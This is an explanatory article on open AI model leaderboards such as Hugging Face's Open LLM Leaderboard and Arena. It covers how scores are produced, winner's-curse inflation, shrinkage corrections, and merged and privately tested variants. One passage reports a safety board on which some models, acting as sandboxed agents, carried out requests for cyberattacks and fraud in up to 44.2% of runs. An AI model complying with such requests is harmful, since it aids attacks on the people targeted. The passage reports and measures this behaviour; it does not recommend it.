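# Selection effects on open model leaderboards and what the rankings say about alignment

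## Open model leaderboards and the alignment claims drawn from them

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their scores on fixed tests or by users' votes. Each entry is one model, along with any software around it. An open model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Users can train the model further on new data, which produces a fine-tune, or combine its weights with those of another model, which produces a merge. They can then submit the result as a new entry, so a leaderboard for open models can grow to thousands of entries.

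People use open model leaderboards to choose a model. Some also cite a high rank as evidence that a model is well aligned, meaning roughly that it behaves as its developers and users intend. Readers need to know how the ranks are produced before they can judge that claim.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets on its website, opened the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023. Its researchers had tried to reproduce other developers' published results and found it nearly impossible. Developers published scores without code, or used prompts and settings that showed the model at its best, according to *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, Hugging Face's June 2024 announcement of the leaderboard's second version. So the company ran every model itself, on the same questions in the same order, with one fixed version of the test software.

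Version 1 averaged six tests, listed in Dataku's *The LLM leaderboard is dead, long live the leaderboard*. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, ARC of school science questions and GSM8K of school mathematics problems. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most likely continuation of a text, and Winogrande whether it can identify who or what a pronoun refers to. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. By 2024 models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, so those tests no longer separated good models from very good ones. Some newer models also showed signs of contamination, meaning that their training data included test items or close copies of them. Contamination affected GSM8K and TruthfulQA most, because some fine-tuning datasets included them.

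Version 2 replaced all six:

- MMLU-Pro, a harder MMLU with ten options per question instead of four
- GPQA, science questions at the level of a doctorate
- MuSR, puzzles of about a thousand words, such as murder mysteries
- the hardest level of MATH, a set of school competition problems
- BBH, 23 mixed tasks in reasoning, language and world knowledge
- IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as "include keyword x".

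Hugging Face also changed the averaging. A model that guesses on a two-option test scores about 50%, so raw scores overstate what weak models can do. The new board rescaled each test so that guessing earned 0 and a perfect paper 100:

normalised score = 100 × (raw score − chance score) / (100 − chance score)

Rescaling scores so that random guessing counts as zero can reverse a ranking, because it changes how much each test weighs in the average. In Hugging Face's example, model A scores 0 on a test with free answers and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. After rescaling, B averages 5 and A averages 2, because guessing alone would score about 50 on the two-option test, so A's 52 is worth little and B's 40 counts as zero.

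Users decided which models went on the board. For version 1, they submitted models to a queue, sometimes many variants at once, and Hugging Face ran them in order of arrival on spare computing capacity. For version 2, Hugging Face let registered users vote on which models to run first. Some top entries had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning and merging. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*, the company evaluated over 11,000 models in all. In a post on the site on 14 March 2025, burtenshaw declared the board "completed, retired, dead" and recommended Chatbot Arena as the first place to look for the best model.

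### Chatbot Arena, now Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions and no answer key. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley opened it in April 2023. It later became LMArena, and on 28 January 2026 it announced its current name, Arena. Arena reported that it had more than 5 million monthly users by then.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of how voters' standards change, describes the voting procedure. A visitor writes a prompt and receives two answers, labelled "Model A" and "Model B", from models the platform has picked. The visitor can write further messages before voting for one model, calling a draw or rejecting both as bad. The platform shows the models' names only after the vote, so, as the study points out, nobody can judge a model by its reputation. Visitors can also choose the two models themselves, but those votes do not count towards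 the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo system in chess. It gives each model a rating R, chosen so that the differences between ratings best predict who wins. On the chess scale the predicted chance that voters prefer A to B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

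Only differences between ratings matter, and small ones mean little. On 22 November 2026 the text board held 427 models and 9.2 million votes, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second at 1,520 (Arena, 2026). A seven-point lead corresponds to a 51% chance of winning a vote. The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked 29th that week with 1,482 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese summary of the board. Under the rating formula, Kimi would still be expected to win about 44 of 100 votes against the leader. IT之家 sensibly notes that the ratings reflect users' preferences, not absolute ability, and that differences within the margin of error count as ties.

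### Where open models compete at the end of 2026

Arena ranks open and closed models together. Models with public weights qualify for listing, but under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes before its rating appears. Developers may also test several unreleased variants on Arena under code names before they publish one. Companies and research institutes make most of the listed models, so the hobbyist merges that filled the Open LLM Leaderboard are rare on Arena.

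Hugging Face has replaced its single large leaderboard with many small ones. In February 2026 it launched Community Evals, which lets the owners of a test dataset host a leaderboard on the dataset's page, as InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) reported. Scores are submitted in a short results file in the model's repository. A badge shows whether a result is verified or comes from the community, according to Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub*. The system is open and keeps a public history of changes. But the old leaderboard's main safeguard, having one operator run every test in the same way, no longer applies to every score, so readers have to check the badge.

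Other organisations also compile rankings. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index that includes open models, and publishes an interval around each value. Two safety leaderboards appeared in the first days of December 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, based on four public tests and one of its own (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). Arena ranks 15 open models by how often they carry out dangerous requests.

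### How a rank becomes an alignment claim

Alignment is how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend, including honesty and avoidance of harm. It differs from capability, which is what a model can do, so a model can excel at mathematics and still flatter its users or invent sources. The *Alignment Leaderboard*, a site that tests 37 behaviours such as admitting uncertainty and refusing harmful requests, distinguishes alignment from the coding, mathematics and exam skills that most benchmarks cover. It describes alignment as whether a model behaves as people would want, especially in difficult situations.

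An alignment claim, as discussed here, is a statement that one model is better aligned than others because it ranks higher on a leaderboard. Such claims often start with someone using the word "alignment" loosely. How well the rank supports the claim depends on whether it comes from a general average score, users' votes or a safety test.

In its June 2024 leaderboard announcement, Hugging Face advised readers interested in "model knowledge rather than alignment or chat capabilities" to look mainly at MMLU-Pro and GPQA. This wording suggests that the other tests, especially IFEval, are relevant to alignment. That is partly right, since following instructions is part of doing what users intend, but IFEval grades only the form of a response, not its content. It also makes up only a sixth of the leaderboard's average, and most of the rest measures knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Ranking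 first on that average therefore mostly reflects capability rather than good alignment.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, March 2024) presented its platform as an answer to the difficulty of evaluating "alignment with human preferences". The phrase is literally accurate, because users' votes record which answers they prefer. But the *EigenBench* slides (Chang, Piff and colleagues), made for the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, omit "with human preferences" and list Chatbot Arena under existing alignment benchmarks, beside two tests of ethical judgement. A voter who prefers a confident answer may not know that it is false, and a vote on a cooking question doesn't show how the model handles a request for help with fraud.

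Developers can also optimize models directly for human preference. In April 2025 Arena stated that the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on its board was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (reproduced in Willison, 2025). In November 2026 Arena listed an "Alignment Index" separately from its text board, so the claim that a model is "first on Arena" is incomplete without the name of the board.

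Safety tests at least score a model's conduct. Arena's staff took 735 requests from 180,000 real conversations for the ranking it published on 3 December 2026. The requests concerned cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, and a model ought to refuse them. Each of the 15 models received every request five times, acting as an agent with tools in a sandbox without internet access, and another language model judged whether it had helped. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6% of runs, Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4% and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%, according to *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a Chinese press report by 凤凰网科技, which called Inkling the steadiest of the group.

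That is a fair description of how the models refuse this kind of request in this setting, but it would go too far as a general verdict on alignment, since the test doesn't cover honesty or flattery. Arena called the board a preview and a comparison among open models only. The figures also depend on what counts as a failure. The average over the 15 models rises from about 15% to 28.8% if a model fails a request by complying at least once in five attempts.

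### Scores and their standard error

A model's score on a fixed test is an average over a limited number of items, so it can differ from the model's true score. The true score is what the model would get on an unlimited supply of items of the same kind. The standard error is the typical size of that difference.

The formula is short. Give each item 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true score is p, the result on a single item has variance p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root:

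standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Since p is not known exactly, the observed score is used in its place. For a score of 80% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points (pp). The observed score lies within two standard errors of the true score in about 19 cases out of 20, so a model that scores 80% on such a test may well have a true score of 77% or 83%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

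Averaging several tests reduces error. If six tests have independent errors of 1.8 percentage points each, their average has an error of 0.7 points. But the rescaling on version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard stretches errors along with scores. On a four-option test, where guessing earns 25%, an error of 1.8 raw points becomes 2.4 normalised points.

Ratings are also less certain when they are based on fewer votes. On 26 February 2026, the leading model on the text board had a rating of 1,503 ± 8 from 6,583 votes, while the fifth-place model had a margin of ± 4 from 38,248 votes. Arena (2026) printed a rank interval beside each rating, showing the range of ranks that were plausible given the data. The leader's interval ran from first to fourth.

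The uncertainty in a model's result depends on whether each run or each request counts as an item. Arena's safety board tests each model on 735 requests, five times each, for a total of 3,675 runs, and a model that complies with a request once is more likely to comply with it again. The standard error of Inkling's 3.6% is therefore somewhere between 0.3 percentage points, if all runs are independent, and 0.7, if the five runs on a request always agree.

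The formula accounts only for random variation in which items a test contains, not for contamination or a poor match between the test and what one wants to measure. It also assumes that the score was not selected for being high. The top score on a leaderboard violates this assumption, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to exceed that model's true score. Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse.

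### What to ask, and in what order

A reader who sees an alignment claim should first check which leaderboard it refers to, the date of the ranking, and whether the rank comes from a general average, votes or a safety test. The statistical questions come next, because the reader needs to know whether a lead is real before interpreting it.

1. How many candidates stood behind the entry, including variants that the developer tested and never published?
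2. Did the developer tune the entry to the test?
3. Is the lead larger than chance and selection would produce between equally good models?
4. What does the ranked score have to do with alignment?
5. How large a discount follows, and how much of the claimed advantage is left?

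## Why the best of many noisy scores is too high

The winner's curse arises even on a fair test that nobody has trained for. Each observed score is the model's true score plus a random error, and a leaderboard ranks models by their observed scores. A model therefore reaches the top through both ability and luck, and its score includes that luck.

### Equally good models with independent errors

The effect is easiest to calculate when only luck separates the models. Suppose that k models have the same true score, and that their errors are independent and follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), with a typical size of one standard error. Each score is right on average, because its error is as likely to be negative as positive, but the top score is too high on average. It falls below the true score only if all k errors are negative, which for ten models happens on one leaderboard in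 2^10 = 1,024.

The size of the excess follows in four steps:

1. The chance that one model's error stays below x standard errors is Φ(x), the area under the bell curve to the left of x.
2. The errors are independent, so the chance that all k stay below x is Φ(x)^k. This is also the chance that the largest error stays below x.
3. For ten models, Φ(x)^10 equals one half at x = 1.5. On half of such leaderboards, then, the winner's score is at least 1.5 standard errors too high.
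4. The average of the largest error, c(k), weights each value of x by how often the largest error falls there:

c(k) = ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. The factor k appears because any of the k models can be the winner, and Φ(x)^(k−1) is the chance that all the others stay below it. The result is

expected top score = true score + c(k) × standard error

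c(k) is 0.56 for two models, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. It grows slowly because very large errors are rare under the bell curve, but it has no upper limit. A developer who picks the best of three variants gets more than half the inflation of one who picks the best of ten.

The 500-item test discussed earlier has a standard error of 1.8 pp at a score of 80%. If a developer runs ten equally good variants on it and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 1.54 × 1.8 = 2.8 pp too high on average. The developer can expect to report about 82.8% for a model whose true score is 80%.

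### Variants that share their errors

The scores of variants in one family rarely have independent errors, because the variants answer the same items and share a base model, so they tend to get the same items right. If the test happens to contain many items that suit the base model, all the variants score too high. The within-family correlation r measures how closely these errors move together, from 0 to 1.

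To see what r does to the winner, split each variant's error into a part that the whole family shares and a part of its own:

error = standard error × (√r × shared part + √(1−r) × own part)

All these parts are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so the total error keeps its size, and any two variants have correlation r. The shared part moves every variant by the same amount. It has no influence on which one wins, and it averages zero. Only the variants' own parts compete, and the largest of those averages c(k). Therefore

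expected inflation = c(k) × standard error × √(1−r)

With r = 0.7, the last factor is √0.3 = 0.55, which cuts the inflation in the example from 2.8 to 1.5 pp. Ten variants with this correlation inflate the top score about as much as three models with independent errors. The table gives the inflation for other numbers of candidates on the same test.

| Equally good candidates | Excess in standard errors, r = 0 | Inflation, r = 0 | Inflation, r = 0.7 |
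|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 pp | 0.6 pp |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.5 pp | 0.8 pp |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 pp | 1.5 pp |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.6 pp | 2.0 pp |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.5 pp | 2.5 pp |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.8 pp | 3.2 pp |

High correlation between the models' errors reduces the upward bias from picking the highest score. The winner's score can still be inaccurate, because the error the models share remains and can push it up or down.

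### Models that differ in true score

Real leaderboards contain better and worse models. Selection then finds better models as well as luckier ones, and the inflation shrinks as the real gaps grow. For two models there is an exact formula. If g is the gap between their true scores and s is the standard error of the difference between their observed scores, then

expected inflation = 0.40 × s × exp(−g²/(2s²))

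With independent errors of equal size, s is 1.41 times the standard error of a single score. When the gap is zero, the inflation is 0.56 standard errors, as before. When the gap is three times s, the inflation is only about 1% of that.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) calculated how inflated the winner's score would be on a test of 500 tasks. When the models' true scores were 50.0% and 50.5%, the winner's score was 1.25 percentage points (pp) too high on average, almost the same as for an exact tie. When the true scores were 50% and 60%, the inflation was 0.008 pp.

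The close case also shows that the top model can be a good choice even when its score is too high. In the simulations of Xu and colleagues, the worse model won 43% of the time. The winner's observed score averaged 51.5%, while its true score averaged 50.3%, barely above the 50.25% expected from picking between the two models at random. Still, choosing the top model did little harm, because the worse one was only half a point behind. *Regret* is how far a choice falls short of the best available one, and *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, treats minimizing it as a separate goal from correcting the winner's estimate. Here the regret averages about 0.2 pp, and the inflation is six times as large. Inflation of this kind matters to someone who cites the score or the lead as evidence, but not to a user who only wants a good model.

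With more candidates, the inflation fades more slowly than one might expect as the gaps between their true values widen. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their 2006 paper on the "optimizer's curse", considered three options with evenly spaced true values. The winner's score was inflated by 0.85 standard errors when all three true values were equal, and by 0.54, 0.21 and 0.07 when the gaps between neighbours were one, two and three standard errors. The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of one standard error because of a programming error.

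*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) argues that reducing the standard error, as a longer test does, does not necessarily remove the problem. The bias depends on how close the best models are to each other relative to the noise, and on a test of any length some models can be close enough for selection to mislead. Such near-ties are likely on a leaderboard where many developers start from the same few base models.

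### The shrinkage formula

A reader who knows how much the models in a pool really differ can estimate how much of a high score to believe. Let the true scores have variance T² around their mean, and let the errors have variance E², where E is the standard error. The observed scores then have variance T² + E². Reliability is the share of this variation that reflects real differences:

reliability = T² / (T² + E²)

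Now take a model whose observed score lies D above the mean. D is the sum of a real advantage t and an error e, and the best estimate of t is reliability × D. To check this, consider what the estimate leaves over, t − reliability × D. Its covariance with D is T² − reliability × (T² + E²), which is zero. If true scores and errors are both normally distributed, zero covariance implies independence, so the leftover averages zero whatever the value of D. This gives the shrinkage formula:

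expected true score = mean + reliability × (observed score − mean)

Suppose the mean score across models is 80% and each score has a standard error of 1.8 pp. If the true scores also have a standard deviation of 1.8 pp, the reliability is 0.5, and a model that scores 85% has an expected true score of 82.5%. If the standard deviation of the true scores is three times as large, the reliability is 0.9 and the expected true score is 84.5%.

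The number of candidates does not appear in the formula because it affects the correction only through the top score. In a larger pool, the top score tends to lie further from the mean and so loses more points. Averaged over many leaderboards, the correction is c(k) × standard error × √(1 − reliability), which at zero reliability equals the result for equally good models. Andrews and colleagues make the same point in Bayesian terms, where a prior describes what one believes about the candidates before seeing any scores. The scores determine who won, so someone who has already taken all of them into account learns nothing more from the winner's identity. Andrews and colleagues add that the corrected score can still be wrong if the prior assumes the wrong mean or spread.

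Readers can estimate the reliability from the leaderboard. The variance of the observed scores, minus the squared standard error, approximates T². This estimate depends on which models are included. If a leaderboard has a long tail of weak models and a tight cluster at the top, the tail raises T², the reliability looks high, and the formula shrinks the leaders' scores too little.

Tweedie's formula drops the assumption that true scores follow a bell curve. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, describe its use in genetics. In the notation used here it reads

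expected true score = x + E² × (slope of log p at x)

where x is the observed score and p is the density of observed scores in the pool. Where p is falling, more models score just below x than just above it. A score of x is then more likely to come from a weaker model with good luck than from a stronger one with bad luck, so the estimate moves down. If p is a bell curve, the slope is −(x − mean)/(T² + E²), and the shrinkage formula follows. The difficulty is estimating p near the top, where there are few models.

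The bell curve assumption can fail badly in practice. Andrews and colleagues simulated the selection of promising neighbourhoods in 50 American city regions, using shrinkage that assumed a normal distribution. The resulting intervals contained the true value in anywhere from 1% to over 80% of simulations, depending on the region.

### Bias at every rank

Sorting models by noisy scores distorts scores across the whole leaderboard. Xu and colleagues define *rank-induced bias* as the expected difference between the observed and the true score of whichever model occupies a given rank. For ten equally good models with independent errors, the bias is +1.54 standard errors at rank 1, +1.00 at rank 2, +0.66 at rank 3 and +0.12 at rank 5. The lower five ranks have biases of the same sizes but negative, reaching −1.54 at rank 10.

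If ten models all had a true score of 80%, the highest score on the 500-item test would on average be 82.8% and the lowest 77.2%. The leader would on average be almost a point ahead of the runner-up. A reader would see a clear winner and a clear loser, even though the differences came only from which items happened to be on the test.

When a leaderboard contains several groups of equally good models, with clear gaps between the groups, the pattern repeats inside each group. The last model in the leading group scores too low, even though it ranks high overall, and the first model in the next group scores too high. The real gap between the two groups is therefore wider than the gap between these two scores.

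Economists have found the same pattern in rankings of places. In *Inference for Losers*, Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022) studied rankings of 50 American city regions by how growing up there affects a child's later income. They treated published estimates as the truth, added a realistic amount of noise and sorted the results, repeating this ten million times. When they used noisy estimates based on families who moved, the estimates were too high for the top regions and too low for the bottom ones. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time at both ends of the ranking and more than 95% of the time in the middle. With much more precise estimates from larger samples, the typical bias was close to zero at every rank.

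### Private test sets and confidence intervals

Keeping the test items secret makes contamination much harder, but as Xu and colleagues point out, it does not reduce the winner's curse, because that bias comes from sampling noise. A hidden test still has a limited number of items. By chance, some models do better on those items than they would on others, and the leaderboard ranks those models first.

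Scoring the winner on a second set of items that played no part in choosing it removes the bias. The winner's luck on the first set does not carry over to fresh items, so its score there is right on average. Splitting an existing test in two provides a second set, but leaves less data for choosing the winner. In simulations based on a job-training experiment, Andrews and colleagues found that choosing the best site from half the data lowered the true benefit of the chosen site by over a quarter. The estimate from the remaining half is also noisier than one from all the data.

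The fresh items have to stay out of every earlier choice, including choices that don't compare different models. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who try many prompts or programs around a model and keep the one that scores best. If they reuse the test items for this search, the winning score can again be too high. Zhang and colleagues propose freezing a shortlist after the search, then repeatedly splitting the items into one part for selection and another for evaluation.

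An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't solve the problem either. It extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed score, and for a model chosen before the results were seen, it contains the true score 95% of the time. Among k equally good models with independent errors, the winner is the one with the largest error, so its interval misses the true score whenever that error exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Each model's error has a 97.5% chance of staying below that limit, so the winner's interval contains its true score with a probability of about 0.975^k. That is 78% for 10 models, 50% for 27 and 8% for 100. When the interval misses, the true score is almost always below it.

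Real differences between candidates weaken this result but don't eliminate it. In the job-training simulations with 13 sites, the interval contained the winner's true effect less than 75% of the time when all the sites were equal, and still less than 82% of the time when Andrews and colleagues gave the sites realistic differences.

### From oil leases to leaderboards

The term "winner's curse" comes from the oil industry. Atlantic Refining won nearly everything it bid for at a sale of drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico, then found that it had overpaid. It asked its researchers for a remedy, as one of them, Ed Capen, recalled in AAPG Explorer's *bidding science saved*. Capen, Clapp and Campbell published their explanation in 1971. Companies estimate the value of a tract with error, and the highest bidder tends to be the one whose estimate is too high, even if estimates are right on average.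 *On Competitive Bidding* later supported this hypothesis with a formal model and showed that it holds more generally.

Thaler (1988) reported auctions of jars of coins worth $8.00. The bidders' average estimate was $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01. Bidders in an auction make many estimates of one object, while a leaderboard has one estimate for each of many models. If the models are equally good, however, the mathematics is the same, because in both cases the winner is the largest of k noisy estimates of a single number.

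Geneticists met the same problem on a much larger scale. A genome-wide association study tests genetic variants, often close to a million or more, for a link with a trait. It reports the strongest links, which tend to look weaker in follow-up studies. *The projack* cites a study of the skin disease psoriasis that tested 480,000 variants. When the researchers checked ten of the most significant ones in a larger group of people, all ten effects were smaller. The strongest effect shrank comparatively little, as one would expect if it was truly much larger than the others.

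According to the review by Forde and colleagues, Göring and co-workers first pointed out how hard the bias is to correct, and argued that only an independent sample gives accurate estimates. Later researchers developed corrections that work without one. Sun and Bull repeatedly resampled the original data to measure the bias, while Zöllner and Pritchard calculated which true effect best explains the data, given that the result had passed the threshold for significance. Forde and colleagues also distinguish between bias from ranking results and bias from reporting only those above a threshold. A similar threshold bias arises in AI when a developer announces a model only if it beats the current record.

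*Inference on Winners* covers the general case of picking the best of several options. A winner's estimate must lie above the runner-up's, and one of the paper's methods corrects for the part of the bell curve that this rules out. The correction can be large when the win is narrow, and it shrinks to almost nothing as the margin grows.

Its main example was JOBSTART, an experiment with job training for school dropouts at 13 American sites in the 1980s. The San Jose site raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, and the US Department of Labor tried to copy its programme at 12 other sites. Participants there earned an estimated $1,135 less than they would have without the programme, although the estimate was too noisy to establish real harm. Andrews and colleagues found that this was not a winner's curse, despite looking like one, because San Jose's lead was so large that their correction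 changed its estimate by at most $3. The poor results at the new sites must have had other causes. For example, those sites may have lacked the San Jose centre's close ties with local employers.

In 2026, Xu and colleagues extended this line of work to language model leaderboards and estimated that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high.

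## Counting the candidates behind an entry

The size of the winner's curse depends on how many candidates competed and how strongly their errors are correlated, and a leaderboard row shows neither. For a developer's own entry, a candidate is any version whose score the developer could have reported instead. If someone claims that the entry ranks first on the whole board, the rival entries are candidates too.

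Most candidates were visible on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but it was hard to tell which rows belonged together. On Arena, developers can test versions under code names and withdraw them, so outsiders may never learn that those versions existed.

### How merging multiplied the entries

A fine-tune takes training data and computing time, while a merge takes two downloaded models and a short script. The simplest script computes a weighted average. Two models with the same architecture have matching lists of weights, so the script can combine each weight W₁ in the first model with its counterpart W₂ in the second:

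merged weight = a × W₁ + (1 − a) × W₂

This works best when both models descend from one base. Models with different bases need an extra step that matches up their internal parts.

Task arithmetic, an older and widely used method, combines changes instead of whole models. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, describe it in three steps:

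1. Subtract the base model's weights W₀ from those of each fine-tune Wᵢ. The difference is the fine-tune's *task vector*.
2. Multiply each task vector by a coefficient αᵢ and add them up. A negative coefficient is meant to remove a skill.
3. Scale the sum by a factor λ and add it to the base.

merged weight = W₀ + λ × Σ αᵢ × (Wᵢ − W₀)

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.56 in one fine-tune and 0.47 in another. The changes are +0.06 and −0.03, and adding both to the base gives 0.53. If λ is 1 and the coefficients sum to 1, task arithmetic reduces to a weighted average of the fine-tunes. The two changes in this example have opposite signs, so they partly cancel. A later method, TIES-Merging, is meant to reduce such conflicts by keeping only the largest changes and dropping those whose sign disagrees with the consensus.

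The number of possible merges grows very quickly with the number of fine-tunes. There are 4,083 ways to choose two or more models to merge from twelve fine-tunes of one base, even before anyone varies the coefficients, and each merge can itself be merged again. Hugging Face paid for evaluation on the Open LLM Leaderboard, so a submitter could make and test another candidate at almost no cost.

### Tracing one family

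Hugging Face recorded the history of each entry in fields that anyone can filter. A copy of the table on Hugging Face lists each entry's base model, generation (the number of steps from that base), and submission date, as well as whether it is a merge and whether it has been flagged for a problem.

On 6 February 2025, users submitted three models whose names and sizes suggest they were built on Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-14B. None of the three is labeled as a merge.

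| Entry | Listed base | Generation | Average | IFEval | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B-Hindi | itself | 0 | 36.3 | 58.3 | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B-Hindi-Custom-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 31.0 | 30.8 | 31.1 | 46.3 |
| QWEN-14B-B100 | Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 41.9 | 77.6 | 54.4 | 46.4 |

A search on the base model field would find only two of the three entries, because the first lists itself as its base model. A careful count also needs a search by name, architecture and number of parameters.

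The scores help to show whether the candidates were near-copies. B100 leads the first Hindi model by 5.7 points, far more than luck among three equal variants would produce. Its lead comes entirely from IFEval and MATH, and it is slightly behind on MMLU-Pro. Some of the gap may come from the test settings, since Hugging Face put the questions into a chat format for B100 but not for the other two.

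Other rows show how a simple count can go wrong in both directions:

- T-VisStar-v0.1 and T-VisStar-7B-v0.1, two merges from one user, have identical scores on all six tests to the last recorded digit. They are almost certainly one model under two names. On a fixed test such a duplicate adds a row but no extra chance of a lucky score.
- L-3.1-Science-Writer-8B has "Removed" in place of its base model, which breaks the trail.
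- The Chinese company 01.AI has 19 rows. They include models of different sizes, for different lengths of text and for different uses, so they are not 19 attempts at one product.

A reader can estimate the share of merges by dividing the number of rows labeled as merges by the total number of rows. This estimate is a minimum because the label relied on submitters to disclose merges. The number of public rows is also a minimum for the number of models tried, since anyone can run the public tests privately and submit only the best model.

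### Disputes over hidden and unlabelled merges

Hugging Face hid merges in the leaderboard's default view. The user gate369, whose merges had reached first place several times, objected in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults* that the setting grouped merges with flagged and deleted models and so made an honest technique look suspect.

Another user, Phil337, answered that merges' scores were misleading. A fine-tune of the small model Mistral 7B scored 66.7 and, in Phil337's experience, performed about as well as merges that scored around 76. Hugging Face's representative said the company could hardly ever reconstruct what data a merge contained, because people were merging "merges of merges of merges of deleted models". The representative added that contamination could enter by accident, and that after a few rounds of merging and fine-tuning,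 good test results often failed to carry over to actual use.

Repeated selection can produce part of this pattern without any contamination. Suppose a hobbyist makes ten equally good variants, keeps the one with the best score, builds ten more from it, and continues for ten rounds. Suppose also that each variant's error has a correlation of 0.7 with its parent's, because both answer the same items in similar ways. The first round adds 1.54 × √(1 − 0.7²) = 1.1 standard errors of luck. In each later round, the winner keeps 70% of the luck so far and adds another 1.1. After ten rounds the total is about 3.6 standard errors, more than the 3.24 expected from the best of 1,000 independent candidates, although the hobbyist tried only 100 models. A high generation number is therefore a warning sign if the developer chose each parent by its score on the same test.

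Luck still doesn't fully explain Phil337's example. If the average of six tests has a standard error of 0.7 points, as in the earlier example with 500 items per test, 3.6 standard errors come to 2.5 points, but the reported gap was more than 9 points. If Phil337's impression was right, something else also raised the merges' scores, probably contamination inherited from their ancestors.

Hiding merges works only if submitters label them. In a later discussion, *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit pointed to entries whose descriptions mentioned merging but whose submitters had declared them unmerged. fblgit named Rombos-LLM-V2.5-Qwen-32b as an example and reported more among the top 50. Hugging Face agreed that merging differs from training a large model and offered to flag such entries. fblgit, who was competing on the board, wanted only the label corrected and did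 not accuse the model of contamination. A "no" in the merge field is therefore weak evidence that a model is unmerged, and the model's description is worth checking too.

### What merging gains on average

Hitit and colleagues measured how much models improve when merged from whatever fine-tunes people have published. They took four base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and 12 public fine-tunes of each. For every base, they merged 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 fine-tunes. When merging fewer than 12, they drew 15 random sets and used the same sets for each merging method. They averaged the results on 16 benchmarks, many of them from the Open LLM Leaderboard.

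Of the six methods, only task arithmetic gave reliable improvements. Its merges beat the base model once they combined a moderate number of fine-tunes, but the average gain was generally under 1%. TIES-Merging and Model Stock, a method that places the merge between the base and the average of the fine-tunes, scored close to the base model. The largest improvement on a single benchmark was 13.07%, but this was the best result from many combinations of model, method and benchmark, so it is a poor guide to what a typical merge gains.

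Because the study averaged over random sets, the winner's curse did not inflate its main result. A leaderboard contestant, however, submits the best merge. With 100 equally good merges and a within-family correlation of 0.7, picking the top score adds 2.5 pp through luck on a single 500-item test. On the average of six such tests, it adds about 1 pp, which is as large as the real gain that Hitit and colleagues typically found. Skilled hobbyists may choose better models to merge than a random draw does. Still, a one-point lead over related merges is not good evidence that a merge is better.

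### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Private testing makes candidates much harder to count. The best-known attempt is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which studied Chatbot Arena from January 2024 to April 2025, using data on about 2 million votes, 243 public models and 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on Arena, and they disclosed this.

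Arena leaves private tests out of the data it publishes, so "The Leaderboard Illusion" used its own sample. From January to March 2025, its researchers ran about 150 comparisons a day on the site and asked the anonymous models who they were. Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so the sampling did not affect the rankings. The researchers identified 64 private models from ten providers and found 14 more whose provider they could not identify. Meta had 27 private models on the main board in the month before it released Llama 4, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Meta had another 16 on Arena's board for image understanding, for a total of 43.

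The count depends on what the models answered. Two of Meta's 27 gave only one identifying answer each, and another developer's fine-tune of Llama could also answer that it is Llama, so the count may be too high. It may also be too low, because a small daily sample can miss variants. Arena did not contest the number in its long reply to the paper.

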